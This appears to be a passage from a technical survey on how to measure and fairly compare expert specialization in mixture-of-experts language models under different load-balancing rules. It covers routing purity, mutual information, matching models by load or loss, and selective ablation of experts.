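| Highest domain (or class) frequency | 0.70 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
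| Routing purity | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Weighted purity | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Expert utilization | 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 1 |
| Load entropy, bits | 2 | 2 | 0.58 | 2 |
| Mean within-label entropy, bits | 1.36 | 2 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Mutual information, bits | 0.64 | 0 | 0.18 | 2 |
| Mutual information divided by load entropy | 0.32 | 0 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Mutual information divided by label entropy | 0.32 | 0 | 0.09 | 1 |

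Routing purity, highest domain frequency and within-label entropy (where lower means more specialized) all rank the nearly collapsed Router C above Router A. Dividing mutual information by load entropy gives the two routers almost equal scores. Weighted purity ranks Router A higher here, but it can fail to show specialization when most of the text comes from one domain. Mutual information divided by label entropy is therefore the safest single measure in the table for comparing models trained under different load-balancing rules.

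Router B scores zero on domains and the maximum on word classes, so one set of labels is not enough to measure specialization. An analyst who uses only domain labels will tend to favor models with wide balancing.

### Changing one thing at a time

A fair comparison needs models that differ only in their balancing. They should have the same number of experts, the same k, and the same gating function, shared experts, training text and number of training tokens. The optimizer and the policy on dropped tokens should match too, because both can affect routing. Some of these choices change a metric even if the loads are equally uneven by other measures. For example, Hou and Yurtsever point out that maximum overload cannot exceed E/k − 1. With 64 experts, this limit falls from 15 to 3 as k rises from 4 to 16.

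The analyst should also run every model on the same evaluation set and count the same tokens. For example, the reference router in Falke and colleagues' testbed has a purity of 1 on domain-specific tokens, which are the only ones they count, but about 0.56 on all tokens.

The next step is to vary method, scope and strength separately. A small experiment could test the load-balancing loss and expert-bias balancing, each over 4 sequences and over 512, with several strengths for each combination. Comparing models with the same method but different scopes would show the effect of scope, and comparing methods at the same scope would show the effect of method. DeepSeek's comparison of domain patterns changed both method and scope at once, so it could not separate their effects.

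Training every model from scratch takes a lot of compute. It takes less to start several branches from one checkpoint and change only the balancing rule, as Tao and colleagues did with their two loss coefficients. The branches share starting weights and training history, so these cannot explain later differences. But routers settle early in training, so a branch from a late checkpoint keeps much of the routing learned under the old rule. The comparison will probably understate the effect the new rule would have had from the start.

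### Equal coefficients do not give equal balance

Two models with the same balancing coefficient can have very different loads. *Slicing and Dicing* covers more than 2,000 pretraining runs, with up to 1,024 experts per layer. Some used a loss coefficient of 0.01 or 0.0001, with expert biases either off or changed in steps of 0.001. The researchers divided the busiest expert's load by the average load in each batch. With the biases on and the step size fixed, this ratio rose sharply as the number of experts increased.

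They suspect that a fixed step is too coarse for a large number of experts, and arithmetic supports this. If a router's scores add up to 1, the average score is 1/16 with 16 experts and 1/1,024 with 1,024 experts. A step of 0.001 is therefore 1.6% of the average score with 16 experts and about 102% with 1,024.

Part of the increase may come from a rise in the ratio's maximum, E/k. In these runs k depends on the size of the experts, so adding experts of the same size raises E and leaves k unchanged. With k = 2, going from 64 to 512 experts raises the maximum from 32 to 256.

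Hou and Yurtsever's models avoid this problem because each token always uses one eighth of the experts. They trained the models first on books and then on code, and measured maximum overload over the last 2,000 steps. The table gives averages over six runs.

| Experts per layer | Loss, coefficient 0.01 | Bias, fixed step of 0.001 | Bias, proportional step, retuned for each size |
|---|---|---|---|
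| 16 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 1.02 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 64 | 1.27 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

With a fixed setting, the busiest expert's excess load more than doubled under the bias method and rose by more than half under the loss. The proportional method stayed more stable, but only after the researchers reduced its strength from 0.001 with 16 experts to 0.0001 with 64.

The effect of a coefficient also depends on the data. In the toy model of *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, a penalty of 0.1 raised the effective number of experts to about 7.0 when the true components were equally common, but only to about 5.4 when some were more common than others. A paper that compares balancing regimes should therefore report the loads each setting produced as well as the coefficient.

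### Matching models by their loads

An analyst can tune each method until the models have the same utilization, rather than the same coefficients, and then compare their specialization. If the methods cannot reach the same utilization, the analyst can compare their full curves of specialization against utilization, as Falke and colleagues did. A method whose curve is higher everywhere allows more specialization at any given utilization. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how even the loads need to be.

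Li and colleagues extend this idea to four measures: accuracy, gradient-mass purity, utilization and load variance. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on all four and better on at least one. Their routing method, which groups training examples with similar gradients, dominated a model trained without any balancing or grouping objective. The load-balancing losses evened out the loads more than their routing method did, but left purity almost unchanged. More even loads therefore did not bring more specialization in these models.

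Whether two models are equally balanced also depends on the sample of tokens used to measure balance. When Hou and Yurtsever trained OLMoE further on code, the average maximum overload per batch was similar for all three balancing methods: 0.95 with a loss coefficient of 0.4, 0.90 with proportional biases and 1.01 with fixed-step biases. But over about a million held-out code tokens, the overload was 0.11 with proportional biases and 0.46 with fixed-step biases, and the model trained with the balancing loss was less balanced than either.

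This is probably because the biases keep changing which expert is overloaded, so the imbalance averages out over many batches. The loss tends to leave the same experts overloaded. Hou and Yurtsever divided the overload over 2,000 steps by the average overload per step in one of the models they trained from scratch. The ratio was above 0.65 in every layer with the loss and never above 0.42 with the biases.

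A broad sample is better for studying specialization, because an expert's overload in one batch is weak evidence of its role in the model. A broad sample also makes results easier to compare. Chen and colleagues calculate maximum overload over a whole validation set, whereas *Slicing and Dicing* uses single batches, so their figures are not equivalent even for the same architecture.

The count should include every selection the router makes, before the layer drops any tokens. Suppose Router C has a capacity factor of 2, so each expert accepts at most 200 of the 400 tokens. Expert 1 then drops 164 of the 364 tokens sent to it. Among the remaining selections, its load is 85% instead of 91%, and utilization rises from 0.34 to 0.40, although the router has not changed. Dropping can also distort the label counts, because which tokens remain can depend on the order in which the software fills each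 expert's places. Reporting the number of dropped selections for each label would reveal this distortion.

Models that match on average can still differ in individual layers. In Hou and Yurtsever's model, the least even layer had roughly six to nine times the overload of the most even one, whether the model was balanced with the loss or with fixed-step biases. Utilization and specialization should therefore be available for each layer.

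The analyst also needs to know how much the results vary across documents and training runs. Hou and Yurtsever resampled their evaluation passages 2,000 times and obtained 95% intervals narrower than 0.006 nats for mutual information. But they trained each of these models only once, so the intervals don't include variation between runs. Comparisons need several seeds per regime, as the bilingual results of Gopinath and colleagues showed, and intervals computed by resampling whole documents.

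### The same number of tokens or the same loss

Models trained on the same number of tokens under different balancing rules can have different losses. Comparing them shows what each rule achieves with a given amount of training, but the effect of balancing on routing can be hard to separate from a general difference in model quality.

Tao and colleagues' two branches are an extreme example. In the first thousand steps after the split, their language-modeling losses were almost equal, at 2.473 with a coefficient of 0.05 and 2.469 with 0.005. About 7,000 steps later, they were 2.523 and 2.358. Any difference in routing at that point could come directly from the balancing rule or from one model getting worse while the other was still improving.

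The branches have similar losses only in the first of the two periods, when the new coefficient had had little time to change the routing. Matching the branches by loss could therefore miss most of the coefficient's effect.

Matching by loss also gives the slower regime more training, so its router and experts have more time to change. The learning rate may differ as well. In *Slicing and Dicing*, it falls to a tenth of its peak by the end of training. If one model reaches the target loss halfway through and another only at the end, they are at different stages of this schedule.

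Models with the same loss on one kind of text can have different losses on another. Hou and Yurtsever trained models on code with and without balancing, for 16,500 steps and on the same number of tokens. The models all reached a perplexity of 2.19 on held-out code, but their perplexity on the older mixture ranged from 7.21 to 7.39, and their mutual information differed by almost a factor of two.

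The length of training can also change the result. At the first measurement, the model with fixed-step biases had a perplexity on the older mixture 0.13 higher than the model without balancing. After twice as many steps on code, the gap was 0.65, and it was still 0.65 after five times as many. An analyst who stopped at the first measurement would have greatly underestimated how much more the biased model forgot.

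Loss may also be too insensitive to show differences between balancing regimes. In *Slicing and Dicing*, most balancing settings gave similar losses with up to 512 experts, even though the loads differed. Those models trained on only about 20 tokens per active parameter, so longer training might have separated their losses.

Matching models by training tokens is the better main comparison because the analyst can fix the token count in advance instead of choosing checkpoints after seeing the results. Plotting specialization against loss at several checkpoints would then show whether a difference remains at equal loss. Using several checkpoints is particularly useful because specialization may rise and fall during training.

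### A minimum set of measures

A comparison should include at least the loads, chance-corrected mutual information and selective ablation. Each can mislead without the others.

The analyst can report expert utilization and load entropy for every layer, both over a broad sample and within single sequences. The within-sequence values show how much the balancing rule allows the router to send different domains to different experts.

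Load can be misleading when domains are unequal in size. Suppose that web pages make up 70% of the training text and three other domains make up 10% each. A top-1 layer with ten experts assigns seven to web pages and one to each of the other domains, so all experts have equal loads during training. On an evaluation set with equal amounts of each domain, each web expert receives 3.6% of the tokens and each of the others receives 25%. Utilization falls to 0.55, although the router has not changed. Load should therefore be measured on text with the same mix of domains as the training data, while equal samples are better for comparing domains.

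Mutual information needs to be measured with at least two sets of labels, one broad (such as subjects) and one fine (such as word classes or narrow concepts). For each set, the analyst can correct for chance by shuffling labels between documents, divide by label entropy, and report the highest possible score. Repeating the calculation with the word held fixed shows how much of the association vocabulary does not explain.

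The adjusted Rand index, a common alternative for comparing groupings, checks whether pairs of items that are together in one grouping are also together in the other. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2015) recommends it when the reference groups are large and equal in size, and recommends adjusted mutual information when they are unequal and some are small. *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* (2026) also notes that the adjusted Rand index mainly reflects the largest groups when sizes are unequal. Mutual information is more suitable here because concepts vary greatly in frequency.

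Even so, mutual information gives little weight to rare concepts. Suppose one concept covers 1% of tokens and three others cover 33% each. A router that gives the rare concept its own expert but routes the other three identically has a mutual information of 0.08 bits out of a possible 1.65, or 5%. With equal samples of all four concepts, the same router would score 41%. Results for each concept would show that the router separates the rare concept perfectly but doesn't distinguish the other three from one another.

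The vocabulary control can hide real concept alignment. For example, the word "photosynthesis" occurs almost only in biology, so knowing the subject adds almost nothing once the word is known. An expert that handles such words would score near zero under the control, even though a person could easily recognize its subject. Reports should therefore give scores both with and without the control.

Mutual information also doesn't show how many experts share a concept. With four equally common domains, it is 2 bits whether each domain has one expert or two. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* describes this kind of subdivision as a particular problem for traditional measures.

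A combination of experts can correspond to a concept even when no single expert does. Suppose a top-2 layer sends half of its legal tokens to experts 1 and 2 and the other half to experts 3 and 4. It sends half of its medical tokens to experts 1 and 3 and the other half to experts 2 and 4. If legal and medical tokens are equally common, every expert receives equal numbers of each. The mutual information between single selections and the domain is zero, although the selected pair always identifies the domain.

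In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang and colleagues make a related criticism of studies that treat experts as independent units. In a small layer, an analyst could calculate the mutual information between the label and the whole set of selected experts, but a layer that selects 8 of 64 experts has about 4.4 billion possible sets. It is more practical to train a classifier to predict the label from all the experts selected for a token, and to evaluate it on documents not used for training.

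Selective ablation shows whether the experts associated with a concept matter for processing it. The analyst should choose the experts using one set of documents, remove them while the model processes another set, and compare the damage with the damage from removing control experts. The analyst should also report how often the experts are used as a separate measure from the damage per token.

Removing one expert at a time can still favor weakly balanced models. Suppose one model sends all code to a single expert, while another, with even loads, splits it equally among five experts that each contribute as much per token. If nothing compensates for the missing expert, removing one might raise the average loss on code by 0.10 nats in the first model but only 0.02 in the second. A fairer test removes enough experts from each model to cover the same share of the concept's selections, and uses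 control groups that cover an equal share.

*ExpertLens* (2026) describes mixture-of-experts models for document search in which no concept belonged to a single expert. In one version, the dominant expert accounted for about two thirds of the positive activations for nearly all concepts. Measuring specialization by removing experts would be difficult in this case, because removing the dominant expert would probably affect many concepts at once, while removing another might have little effect on any. The researchers suspect that experts do not specialize in single concepts because a document usually contains several themes.

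Ablation also needs a large sample. With 200 token positions per test, Engmann and colleagues' 95% intervals for Cohen's d were about ±0.14. If d differed by 0.1 between two models, the 95% interval for the difference would exclude zero only with about 770 independent positions per model. Comparisons should use the same layers in each model, because in OLMoE, removing one expert changed the layer's output about 41 times as much in the last layer as in the first.
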